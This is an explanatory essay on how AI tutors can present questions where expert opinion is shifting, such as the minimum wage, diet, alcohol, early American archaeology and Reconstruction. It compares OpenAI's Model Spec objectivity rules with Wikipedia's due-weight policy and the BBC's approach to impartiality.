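# How AI tutors should present questions where scholarly consensus is shifting

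## What it means for expert opinion to shift

Expert opinion on a question shifts when the share of qualified researchers who accept a given answer changes. It has shifted on diet, wages and parts of history, sometimes within one student's time at school. Students now ask about these topics with AI tutors, which are chatbots that companies have set up to teach, not just to answer questions. The tutor has to explain, usually in a few sentences, what most researchers currently think, what a minority thinks and which disputes are unresolved.

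Economists who study the minimum wage disagree about whether raising it costs jobs. In 2013 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago that regularly polls prominent economists, asked its panel whether raising the US federal minimum to $9 an hour would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find a job. Of the panel, 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain, while the rest had no opinion or did not answer. An introductory economics course suggests that a higher minimum does cost jobs, because employers buy less labour when its price rises. A tutor that teaches this answer gives the student a position that about a third of the panel held. One panellist, Richard Thaler, wrote that he knew "the Econ 101 answer" but that the evidence put the effect somewhere between small and zero.

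A plain "no" would also leave out part of the panel's view. When the panel considered a much larger minimum wage increase in 2021, to $15, 45% agreed that it would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states and 14% disagreed, according to FEE, a free-market commentary outlet.

"Experts disagree" is true, but a student who hears only that won't learn how many economists stand on each side or what they disagree about, and may well picture two equal camps. In comments that the Clark Center published with the 2021 poll, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wrote that modest minimum wage increases had not raised unemployment but that a jump to $15 was not modest. Daron Acemoglu of MIT also thought that small increases did little harm to employment, but said he did not know what $15 would do. Both were fairly confident about small increases, but neither extended that confidence to $15.

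### Consensus, minority, fringe and live controversy

Consensus is broad agreement among the researchers who study a question. It comes in degrees, and pollsters can measure it. For example, climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet.

A minority view is a position that a real share of qualified researchers hold and defend in current scholarly work. One example is the view of the 14% of the 2021 panel who doubted that a $15 minimum wage would lower employment in many states. A fringe view has almost no support among qualified researchers, however popular it is elsewhere. Creationism is the standard example. In *Learning from each other*, a comparison of how science and social studies teachers handle controversy, Journell (2013) notes that most scientists accept evolution as the only explanation for life on Earth, while many deeply religious people outside science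 remain sceptical. Presenting creationism and evolution as equally supported would be false balance.

In a live controversy, qualified researchers are divided now, as the 2013 panel was over the $9 minimum wage.

These categories have no sharp boundaries. There is no agreed percentage at which a minority view becomes a fringe one, and a position with 3% support could be either, depending on who holds it and whether they still publish serious work defending it.

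### Open, settled and tipping questions

In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Diana Hess, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called an issue settled when there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted, and open when it is a matter of live controversy. She calls an issue "tipping" when it is moving from one state to the other, in either direction.

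New evidence or a change in social norms can open or settle a question, as Journell explains. He gives the example of whether interracial marriage should be legal, which was controversial in parts of the United States well into the twentieth century. Norms changed, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, and most Americans now consider the question settled. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (2021), a history teacher's summary of a chapter from Hess and Paula McAvoy's *The Political Classroom*, reports that same-sex marriage was moving the same way when the book was published in 2015. Both examples involve changing norms, whereas the employment effect of the minimum wage became an open question mainly because economists found new data and new ways of comparing places.

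Hess's scheme leaves some doubt about whose disagreement counts. Pace (2022), in *Learning to Teach Controversial Issues*, defines a settled issue as one that people used to dispute but no longer debate. She lists "Do humans contribute to climate change?" as settled, although many people still debate it publicly. The example fits her definition only if the debate that counts is the one among climate researchers. That seems the right reading for questions of fact, and it means that a question can be settled among researchers while other people still argue about it. For this reason, STEM Teaching Tools' *Teaching Controversial Science Topics*, a guide for science teachers, separates the scientific side of a controversy from the social side. It warns that the public can mistake scientists' ordinary caution about their conclusions for a lack of proof.

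Hess also separates empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions, which ask what we should do. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is an empirical question, but the policy question of whether Congress should raise it depends on how much weight one gives to the workers who gain and those who lose.

The 2013 poll shows how much economists' answers to a factual question can differ from their views on policy. The panel had split evenly on the factual question. But when the Clark Center also asked whether the costs of a $9 minimum wage, indexed to inflation, were small enough compared with the benefits to make it a desirable policy, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of low-skilled jobs, but thought higher pay would more than make up for it in low-skilled workers' expected earnings. Robert Hall of Stanford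 knew of fairly clean natural experiments (comparisons that arise when, say, one state raises its minimum and its neighbour does not) that had found no effect on jobs. He still doubted the policy, because he thought somewhat more skilled workers would gain at the expense of the least skilled.

### Finding out what experts think

The most direct way to measure expert opinion is to poll a panel and record the shares who agree with a statement, are uncertain or disagree. The results depend heavily on the statement, as three polls of the same panel show (its membership changed somewhat over the years).

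| Year | What the panel judged | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find work | 34% | 32% |
| 2015 | $15, phased in by 2020, would make low-wage employment "substantially lower" | 26% | 24% |
| 2021 | $15 would "lower" low-wage employment in many states | 45% | 14% |

The 2015 shares come from the *Washington Examiner* article *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, which noted that the most common answer was "uncertain". Chicago Booth, the business school that houses the panel, put that group at nearly 40%. The 2021 question left out the word "substantially", as Judith Chevalier of Yale pointed out in her Clark Center comment, so the last two rows alone are not enough to conclude that economists had turned against a $15 minimum. She added that no existing study could rule out some effect. Abhijit Banerjee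 of MIT asked how he should vote if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. The wording is probably not the whole explanation, since the 2021 vote took place in the middle of the pandemic and David Autor of MIT wrote that this made him extra nervous about $15. Still, we can't tell from the polls how much opinion moved. Since September 2022 the panel's organisers have used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page.

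Poll results also depend on who is surveyed. The 2013 panel had 38 members from nine leading American universities. Fox News reported that the Employment Policies Institute, a think tank critical of minimum-wage increases, surveyed more than 160 economists and found that nearly three-quarters opposed a $15 minimum. This was a different group answering a policy question, so the figure is weak evidence of how many economists expect job losses.

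A systematic review assesses the research on a question rather than researchers' opinions. Reviewers decide in advance which databases to search and which studies to include, judge the quality of each study, and where possible combine the results into one estimate. This helps prevent them from choosing the studies they prefer. The review does not measure how many experts accept the estimate, and two teams with different inclusion rules can reach different answers to the same question. Reviews also reflect gaps in the literature, so if researchers do not publish null results, the combined estimate will be too large. A review also leaves out studies published after its last search.

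In a few fields, experts meet to write a formal assessment. The best known are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC rates its confidence in its main findings from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. It also uses fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. No other method gives a tutor so much ready-made language about uncertainty. However, full IPCC assessments appear six or more years apart, governments approve the summaries line by line, and historians and labour economists have nothing comparable.

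Official guidance, meaning what a government body, professional association or exam board tells people to do or teach, is the easiest to find. It usually rests on research, but the people who write it also have to consider cost, what the public will follow and what schools can manage. Guidance can therefore differ between two countries whose scientists read the same studies. It can also stay in force for years after research opinion has moved, because the next revision is not yet due.

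### Where a language model's account comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind an AI tutor, learns about a field in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast collection of web pages, books and papers, from which it learns which answers tend to follow which questions. A claim repeated in thousands of old study guides can influence the model more than one made in a dozen recent articles, regardless of what researchers now think of either. The training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Developers then tune the model on sample answers and on ratings of its output, which affects both the content and the manner of its answers, including how readily it hedges or declines to take a side. Many products add retrieval, in which software looks up current documents and gives them to the model to read before it answers.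 Retrieval can supply information from after the cutoff, but only what appears in the documents the search returns, and the model still has to weigh those documents against each other.

### What an AI tutor is

An AI tutor is typically a general model with teaching behaviour added. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes one example in ChatGPT, which the company built by giving the existing model written instructions. It replies with guiding questions, hints and quizzes, and students can switch it off mid-conversation. In August 2026 OpenAI added a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, and according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users its system judges to be under 18 are placed in that version automatically. Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, has been part of its Gemini chatbot since August 2025. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools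 worldwide* that Google announced in November 2026 that it was bringing the feature to Google Classroom worldwide, for schools that have enabled Gemini, and piloting it in Search at selected American schools. The nonprofit Khan Academy offers a tutor called Khanmigo.

AI tutors are built on general models, so a tutor's account of economics or nutrition comes largely from the underlying model. The large trials of these products provide little evidence of how good that account is, because they have mostly tested maths, where the answers taught in school don't change. Rojas, for example, reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in maths scores over eight weeks of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone. In a large study of Khan Academy's maths program, access to Khanmigo added nothing to what students gained from practice alone (Barshay, 2026, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't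 want its questions, either*).

A traditional search engine returns a list of pages with their publishers' names, and a student who opens two of them may notice that they conflict, but a tutor gives her a single account. She does not yet know the subject, so she is badly placed to spot a dated or lopsided answer, and she has some reason to trust the tutor, particularly if her school supplied it. Guiding questions make the problem harder to see. A tutor that asks what employers do when the price of labour rises has steered her towards the answer that employers cut jobs, without asserting it.

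She may also have an exam. If the mark scheme rewards the supply-and-demand diagram, she could lose marks for giving Thaler's answer, however well it reflects the research.

Tutors can be compared on their calibration to expert disagreement, which is how closely a tutor's description of how divided experts are matches how divided they actually are. If 45% of a panel agree with a statement and the tutor tells the student that 80% do, it has overstated agreement by 35 percentage points. In practice, tutors more often say "most economists" or "some researchers", and a tester has to decide what numbers those words stand for. Calibration is measured against the experts' votes, so a tutor could be perfectly calibrated in a year when the experts were wrong.

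## How expert opinion moved on diet, wages and the past

Researchers can replace a view, narrow it to certain conditions, become less certain of it, or split into camps over it. A student who learned the old view needs a different correction in each case. A view that has been replaced is wrong, but one that has been narrowed still holds for some people or circumstances, so a tutor that says it has been reversed overstates the change.

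### Dietary cholesterol and saturated fat

In 1968 the American Heart Association advised people to eat no more than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day and no more than three egg yolks a week. A large yolk contains nearly 200 milligrams. The reasoning was that cholesterol in food raises cholesterol in the blood, which helps to form the plaques that block arteries.

The weak step in the argument was from cholesterol in food to cholesterol in the blood. The liver makes most of the body's cholesterol, and in most people it makes less when they eat more. Ancel Keys, the physiologist who did most to link diet to heart disease, himself found in feeding experiments that cholesterol in food affected blood cholesterol much less than saturated fat did. In 1999 Frank Hu and colleagues reported on nearly 118,000 American nurses and other health professionals. Those who ate up to an egg a day had no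 more heart disease or strokes than those who seldom ate eggs, except perhaps among people with diabetes. Official American guidance dropped the 300-milligram limit in 2015.

Some researchers still see a risk in dietary cholesterol. Victor Zhong and colleagues pooled six American studies in 2019 and linked each extra 300 milligrams a day to a 17% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. But studies of what people choose to eat can't easily separate the effect of eggs from that of foods often eaten with them, such as bacon. Sharayah Carter and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by putting the same adults on different diets for five weeks each. LDL, the form of blood cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, rose with the saturated fat in the diets but not with the cholesterol. The trial was small, the egg industry helped to pay for it, and it measured LDL rather than heart attacks.

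Most researchers still hold that high LDL causes heart disease and that saturated fat raises LDL, but they have narrowed the dietary advice they base on this. In 2006, investigators in the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of nearly 49,000 American women, reported that women assigned to a low-fat diet had no fewer heart attacks over about eight years. Two analyses in 2010 seemed to conflict. Patty Siri-Tarino and colleagues combined 21 studies that had followed people over time and found no clear link between saturated fat and heart disease. Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues combined eight trials and calculated that people who replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, found in many vegetable oils, had 19% fewer coronary events.

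Both results can be true, because people who eat less saturated fat eat more of something else, and they may benefit if it is vegetable oil but not if it is white bread. A 2020 review for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, found that eating less saturated fat reduced cardiovascular events by 17%, with little or no effect on deaths. The benefit also seems to depend on how high a person's risk already is. In December 2025, Jeremy Steen and colleagues reviewed 17 trials and found worthwhile benefits for people at high risk, but little or none over five years for people at low risk. "Scientists were wrong about saturated fat" is therefore a bad summary of the evidence, although many students will have heard it.

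### Moderate drinking

By the 1980s epidemiologists had repeatedly found a J-shaped curve, in which moderate drinkers died less often than either heavy drinkers or non-drinkers. Meir Stampfer and colleagues reported in 1988 that moderate drinkers among some 87,000 American nurses had less coronary disease. In the same year Gerald Shaper and colleagues, who were following a large group of British men, proposed that many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were ill. Moderate drinkers would look healthy next to them even if alcohol did nothing for the heart.

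The protective view held up well for another two decades. It had a plausible mechanism, since alcohol raises HDL, a form of cholesterol associated with less heart disease. In 2006, Augusto Di Castelnuovo and colleagues combined 34 studies and found that the lightest drinkers had a death rate up to about 18% lower than non-drinkers.

Genetic evidence weakened the case. Many people in East Asia inherit gene variants that make drinking unpleasant. Illness doesn't change which variants a person has, so researchers can use them to compare lighter and heavier drinkers without Shaper's problem. Iona Millwood and colleagues did this in China in 2019. Stroke risk followed a J-shaped curve when they used people's reports of how much they drank, but rose steadily with alcohol when they used genes. The genetic analysis showed no clear effect on heart attacks, harmful or protective. In 2023 Jinhui Zhao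 and colleagues reanalysed 107 studies and found no significant reduction in deaths among light drinkers after correcting for faults such as counting former drinkers as non-drinkers.

Researchers remain split. In December 2024 a committee of the US National Academies, which had set aside studies with former drinkers in the comparison group, still found lower overall mortality but more breast cancer among moderate drinkers. A few weeks later another expert group working for the US government concluded in a published draft that risk starts to rise at low levels of drinking. A long randomised trial might settle the matter. The US National Institutes of Health began one but stopped it in 2018, after an inquiry found that staff had sought alcohol industry money for it. A Spanish trial is under way.

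Researchers are now much less certain that light drinking is beneficial. The harm from heavy drinking was never in dispute, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed alcoholic drinks as a cause of cancer since 1988.

An accurate three-sentence summary of each question would have read roughly as follows.

| Year | Fat and cholesterol | Moderate drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, which causes heart disease. Cholesterol in food raises it too, though by less. Most experts advise eating less fat of all kinds and limiting eggs. | Moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers. Many researchers think alcohol protects the heart, but some suspect that illness had made many of the non-drinkers stop. Heavy drinking is harmful. |
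| 2010 | Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowers the risk of heart disease. Replacing it with refined carbohydrate probably does not. Cholesterol in food matters less than experts once thought, and an egg a day looks safe for most healthy people. | Most researchers think light drinking probably lowers the risk of heart disease, though no long trial has tested this. Even moderate drinking raises the risk of breast cancer. A minority thinks faulty comparisons explain the benefit to the heart. |
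| 2026 | Saturated fat raises LDL, and LDL causes heart disease. Most researchers favour unsaturated fats instead, but they disagree about how much people at low risk gain. Cholesterol in food has a small effect on most people. | Alcohol causes several cancers, and some of the risk begins at low levels of drinking. Researchers disagree about whether light drinking protects the heart, and more of them doubt it than in 2010. Few would advise a non-drinker to start. |

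### The minimum wage

In the textbook model, a minimum wage makes labour more expensive, which reduces employment in two ways. Firms replace some workers with machines, and they raise prices, sell less and need fewer staff. Dube and Lindner's survey of the research, *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (2024), gives the formula for a competitive market. The percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in wages is −(1 − s)σ − sη, where s is labour's share of production, σ measures how easily firms can swap labour for capital, and η measures how sharply customers cut back when prices rise. If s is 0.3, σ is 0.2 and η is 1, a 10% rise in wages cuts employment by 4.4%. Neither term can be positive, so in this model a binding minimum wage can't create jobs.

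A minimum wage can raise both pay and employment in a model where employers have the power to set wages, because a firm that holds pay down attracts fewer workers than it could use. George Stigler, a leading critic of minimum wages, argued in 1946 that few low-wage markets fit this model. In the same year Richard Lester published a survey of business executives, who said that demand for their products affected how many people they employed far more than wages did. Milton Friedman replied that executives might not be able to explain their own decisions, just as a good pool player can't explain the physics of his shots. By the 1960s most economists had sided with Stigler and Friedman, and studies of national employment figures over time seemed to support them.

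Those studies had no control group. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19% in April 1992, David Card and Alan Krueger used neighbouring Pennsylvania, where the minimum did not rise, as a control. They surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the change, and reported in 1994 that employment in New Jersey had not fallen relative to Pennsylvania, and if anything had risen. James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate, compared the idea that a higher minimum could raise employment to a claim that water runs uphill.

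More serious criticism came from David Neumark and William Wascher. In a 1992 paper, they had compared many states over time and found job losses among teenagers. In 2000 they used restaurants' payroll records to challenge the New Jersey result. Card and Krueger answered with government payroll data and again found little effect. Each side could question the other's methods. As Dube and Lindner note, the negative estimate in the 1992 paper depended on adjusting for the share of teenagers in school, and was positive without that adjustment.

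Economists never returned to the old consensus. By 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich had extended the border comparison to counties across the United States and found no significant job losses. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Dube and colleagues examined 138 state-level minimum wage increases. They found that jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, but almost as many were added just above it.

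Economists also disagree about what the accumulated studies show, and Neumark and Shirley (2021) set out to explain why in *Myth or Measurement*. They found that almost 80% of American studies since the early 1990s pointed to job losses, according to UC Irvine's *How economists learned to love minimum wage hikes* (2021). Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, measured the size of the losses instead. The own-wage elasticity is the percentage change in employment caused by a minimum wage policy, divided by the percentage change in wages it causes. The median in 72 published studies was −0.13, which means that job losses cancel about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. The two findings are compatible because most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small. A student who hears only one of them will get the wrong idea of the literature.

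The argument resumed in 2026, when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reanalyzed the data behind the 2019 study in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (2026) and found significant job losses, especially in restaurants. One of their main objections is that Cengiz and colleagues measured employment as a share of each state's population. If a state loses 2% of its jobs and 2% of its people, that share stays the same. Whether this is a flaw depends on why people left. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong* (2026) points out that if they moved because of housing costs, for example, dividing by population is correct. It also reports the economist Jonathan Roth's concern that employment in some of these states may have been falling before the minimum wage went up.

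Both camps then studied the same policy in California. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20, about 77% of the state's median hourly wage. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimates that wages rose by about 7%. Its estimate of the own-wage elasticity is −0.19 by a conventional method and −0.04 by one that matches California more closely to its comparison states, which imply that employment fell by about 1.3% and 0.3% respectively. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), since revised to answer Dube, puts the fall at about 3.5% after two years. Both papers use the same two government data sets.

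Economists agree more about small minimum wage increases than about large ones. *The heterogeneous effects of large and small minimum wage changes*, whose analysis plan was partly fixed in advance, found that small increases had no detectable effect on hours worked. Lise and Nath (2025), in *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities*, found that the large increase in Minneapolis substantially reduced employment in restaurants, retail and health care. So some economists now apply the textbook prediction only to large increases, while others dispute even that, and a third group still defends the prediction in general.

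The best record of how opinion moved comes from surveys of American Economic Association members, who have judged the same statement since 1990: "A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers." *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) gives the results.

| Survey | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
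| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 2020–21 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% |

Outright agreement fell by half. Yet 65% of economists in the latest survey still accepted the statement, including those who attached a condition, though the survey did not record what the conditions were. The two economists also calculate an index of spread, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when each of the three answers gets a third of the responses. It rose from 0.83 in 1990 to 1.00, its maximum. The samples differ somewhat, since the early surveys went out by post and the last one was online, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

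Commentators often begin with an earlier figure of 90% agreement, whose source is harder to trace. FEE, quoting Bloomberg, attributes it to a 1978 survey of the association's members, while Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* cites a poll from the late 1940s.

The Chicago panel's polls are a poor guide to the trend because the wording changed each time. Published figures for the same poll also differ. For 2021, the Cato Institute reports 50% agreement and FEE reports 45%, probably because Cato leaves out panellists who gave no opinion.

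| Year | An accurate summary of the minimum wage |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Most economists think a minimum wage costs some young and unskilled workers their jobs. Their evidence comes mainly from national employment figures over time. About one in six disagrees. |
| 2010 | Economists disagree about whether minimum wages cost jobs. Comparisons of neighbouring areas tend to show little or no loss from modest increases, while some comparisons across states show losses among teenagers. Most economists still expect some loss, many of them only under certain conditions. |
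| 2026 | Most estimates of the jobs lost to past American increases are small, though some economists argue that the methods behind the lowest ones are faulty. Economists are less sure about large increases, and teams studying California's $20 minimum disagree. In the latest large survey about 30% agreed outright that minimum wages raise unemployment among young and unskilled workers, 35% agreed with conditions and 35% disagreed. |

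### The first Americans

For much of the twentieth century most archaeologists thought that the first Americans were the Clovis people, known for the fluted stone spear points they made about 13,000 years ago. On this account, called "Clovis first", their ancestors crossed from Siberia and walked south through a gap between two ice sheets. Excavators repeatedly proposed older sites, but sceptics disputed the dates.

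The Monte Verde site in southern Chile ended that consensus. Tom Dillehay and his colleagues had found wooden tools, the foundations of a building and a fire pit there, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago. In 1997 David Meltzer of Southern Methodist University led a group of archaeologists to the site, including some who had doubted the date. They saw no reason to question it, according to Live Science, and Monte Verde entered the textbooks. In National Geographic's *When did humans arrive in the Americas*, the Brazilian archaeologist Mírian Liza Alves Forancelli Pacheco said that the site made people look again at others. Because the inland gap seemed to have opened too late for people to have reached Chile by 14,500 years ago, many archaeologists also came to favour a route down the Pacific coast.

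In March 2026 Todd Surovell of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues published *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization* in *Science*. Their study was the first independent investigation of the site in nearly 50 years. Their main argument is that volcanic ash from an eruption about 11,000 years ago lies beneath the layer they matched to the archaeological remains, so the remains must be younger than the ash. They concluded that the site is probably less than 8,600 years old, SciTechDaily reports.

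The argument works only if Surovell's team matched the right layers. Meltzer objected that they had sampled places tens to hundreds of metres from the site. *Three Critiques* (2026), a set of replies from other specialists, argues in more detail that the sediments the team recorded do not match those at Monte Verde and appear to have filled the valley later. If so, the ash dates a different deposit. The dispute continues, and new digging at the site could settle it.

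A younger date for Monte Verde would not by itself bring back "Clovis first", and Surovell's team accept that people may have arrived earlier. Human footprints at White Sands in New Mexico have been the more startling evidence of an earlier arrival since 2021, when researchers dated them to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago. Critics argued that the seeds used for dating came from a water plant, which can take up old carbon and look older than it is. The original team answered in 2023 with dates from pollen and quartz grains, and in 2025 Vance Holliday and colleagues got similar ages from old lake-bed mud. Some archaeologists still doubt the dates. Surovell's team did not re-date the footprints, as IFLScience notes.

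### Reconstruction

Reconstruction was the period after the American Civil War, usually dated 1865 to 1877, when the federal government brought the defeated Southern states back into the Union and Black men there first voted and held office. In the early twentieth century, the standard history came from William Dunning of Columbia University and his students, known as the Dunning School. They argued that vengeful Northern politicians forced corrupt governments on the South with the votes of freed people who were unfit to take part in politics, and that white Southerners then restored honest rule.

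W. E. B. Du Bois challenged this account in a 1910 paper and at length in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). He credited the Reconstruction governments with founding public schools across the South, and argued that historians had left out Black people's own testimony. Most white historians ignored him. Opinion turned in the 1950s and 1960s, during the civil rights movement, and Kenneth Stampp's *The Era of Reconstruction* (1965) brought the new view to a wide audience. By the time Eric Foner's *Reconstruction* (1988) became the standard account, historians had fully replaced the Dunning School's interpretation.

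Archival records could disprove some of the Dunning school's claims. Black legislators did not dominate the Southern states, for example, and held a majority in a legislative chamber only in South Carolina. But much of the evidence was not new. Dunning's students knew about corruption in the Southern governments, and so did Foner, who compared it with corruption in Northern cities in the same period. The biggest change was that historians stopped assuming Black citizens were unfit to govern, and the same records then supported a different account.

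Today's disputes are also largely about interpretation. Historians agree on most of the events but disagree about whether Reconstruction failed or its opponents overthrew it, how much land reform could have achieved, and when the period began and ended. Manisha Sinha's *The Rise and Fall of the Second American Republic* (2024) covers 1860 to 1920, including the wars against Native nations and the campaign for women's suffrage. Bennett Parten's *Somewhere Toward Freedom* (2025) follows the freed people who joined General Sherman's march through Georgia and treats their journey as part of how Reconstruction began. No document could prove that 1920 is the right end date, so a historian defends it by showing what the longer period helps to explain. Another historian can accept every fact in Sinha's book and still prefer 1877.

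The summaries for Reconstruction have therefore changed little since 1990, while those for the first Americans have changed twice.

| Year | Reconstruction | The first Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Reconstruction was a serious attempt at democracy across racial lines, and white violence helped to end it. Historians have rejected the Dunning School's account. They disagree about how far-reaching the changes were and whether more was possible. | Most archaeologists think the Clovis people came first. They probably walked south between two ice sheets. Excavators have proposed older sites, including Monte Verde, but most of their colleagues are not convinced. |
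| 2010 | Historians still hold the view that replaced the Dunning School's. They now pay more attention to how freed people organised politically for themselves. They disagree about how far Reconstruction reached beyond the South and when it ended. | People reached the Americas before Clovis. Monte Verde, at about 14,500 years old, is the best-known evidence. Archaeologists disagree about how much earlier people came and by which route. |
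| 2026 | Historians still hold that view, and no serious group defends the Dunning School. Many now set Reconstruction in a longer and wider story that includes the West. They disagree about where that story starts and stops, and about why Reconstruction ended. | Most archaeologists still think people arrived before Clovis. Footprints in New Mexico may be more than 20,000 years old, though some researchers doubt the dates. A 2026 study argues that Monte Verde is thousands of years younger than the textbooks say, and several specialists reject its geology. |

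## The view that a tutor should weight each position as experts do

On one view, a tutor should report how experts currently divide on a question and give each position space in proportion to its support. The tutor presents the majority view first and at the greatest length. It gives a minority view less space but includes the best argument for it, and leaves out fringe views unless the student asks. If a student asked about Reconstruction, the tutor would say that historians disagree about when it ended, and would present the Dunning School only as part of the field's history.

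People who hold this view argue that the student can't yet judge the evidence herself, and that anyone can check how experts divide by looking at a poll or a review. A tutor that reports this division also avoids choosing sides for millions of students at once. People can hold this view without thinking that the majority is always right.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, under "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views on a topic, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

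OpenAI's guidance depends on the type of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. On a matter of taste, it can simply chat. Where no valid opposing view exists, OpenAI wants the model to answer directly and considers "false neutrality" a mistake.

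Many questions that students ask are partly factual and partly moral, and OpenAI's own example is not much help with these. Its model answer to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should rise gives one paragraph to the benefits and one to the drawbacks. One of the drawbacks is that higher taxes could discourage investment. That is an empirical claim, and economists have views on how large the effect is, but the answer leaves out how many of them expect a large one. A tutor that copied this pattern for the minimum wage would present both sides without showing the student how economists' views are divided.

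*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard for controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve of it. This suits the question of whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, since economists have no special authority over how to weigh the workers who gain against those who lose. The standard works badly for factual questions, because an account of evolution that biologists and creationists approved of at the same rate would teach biology poorly.

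OpenAI also forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A tutor that described only the studies finding job losses would break this rule even if everything it said were true.

The objectivity rule is a default, though, and explicit instructions can override it. A student can ask for a one-sided case to practise for a debate. Developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can also ask for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction. A company could give a history or economics tutor a similar instruction.

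OpenAI sets tighter limits for ChatGPT itself, where customisation by outsiders must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users forming an informed opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment never to use the company's own background instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That should cover study mode, which OpenAI built out of such instructions. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, including schools, to keep to the same principles but doesn't require it. For students aged 13 to 17, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds safety rules and leaves the rest of the Model Spec in force.

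The company has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the text around five values. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear. So a tutor that has inferred a student's politics from earlier chats should not slant its economics teaching to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

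*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI added guidance that the model should not turn a request for help into a lecture the user didn't want. This bears on tutoring because a student who needs one step of a supply-and-demand diagram checked may not want a survey of labour economics with it.

These are OpenAI's aims, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully meet them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Newer models have since replaced those, and the figure covers every kind of rule, so it gives little idea of how well a current tutor weights expert opinion.

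### Wikipedia and the BBC

Wikipedia's editors have followed a similar rule, called due weight, for more than twenty years. An article should represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. Support among the general public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count.

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, suggested a test in 2003. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, she should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If she can do neither, the view doesn't belong in the article, even if it is true and she can prove it. A tutor could use the same test. Anyone who knows the minimum wage literature can name David Neumark on one side and Arindrajit Dube on the other, but nobody could name a serious historian who now defends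 the Dunning School.

Wikipedia can leave a fringe view such as flat-Earth belief out of its article on the Earth and give it a separate article for interested readers. A tutor can similarly leave such views out of its first answer and explain them when a student asks.

The BBC came to due weight after its producers had often met their duty to be impartial by inviting someone from each side. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought the coverage was good on the whole, but found that programme makers applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and so gave too much attention to marginal opinion on subjects such as climate change and the MMR vaccine. To illustrate this, he imagined a programme in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, a campaigner says they make five,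 and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on.

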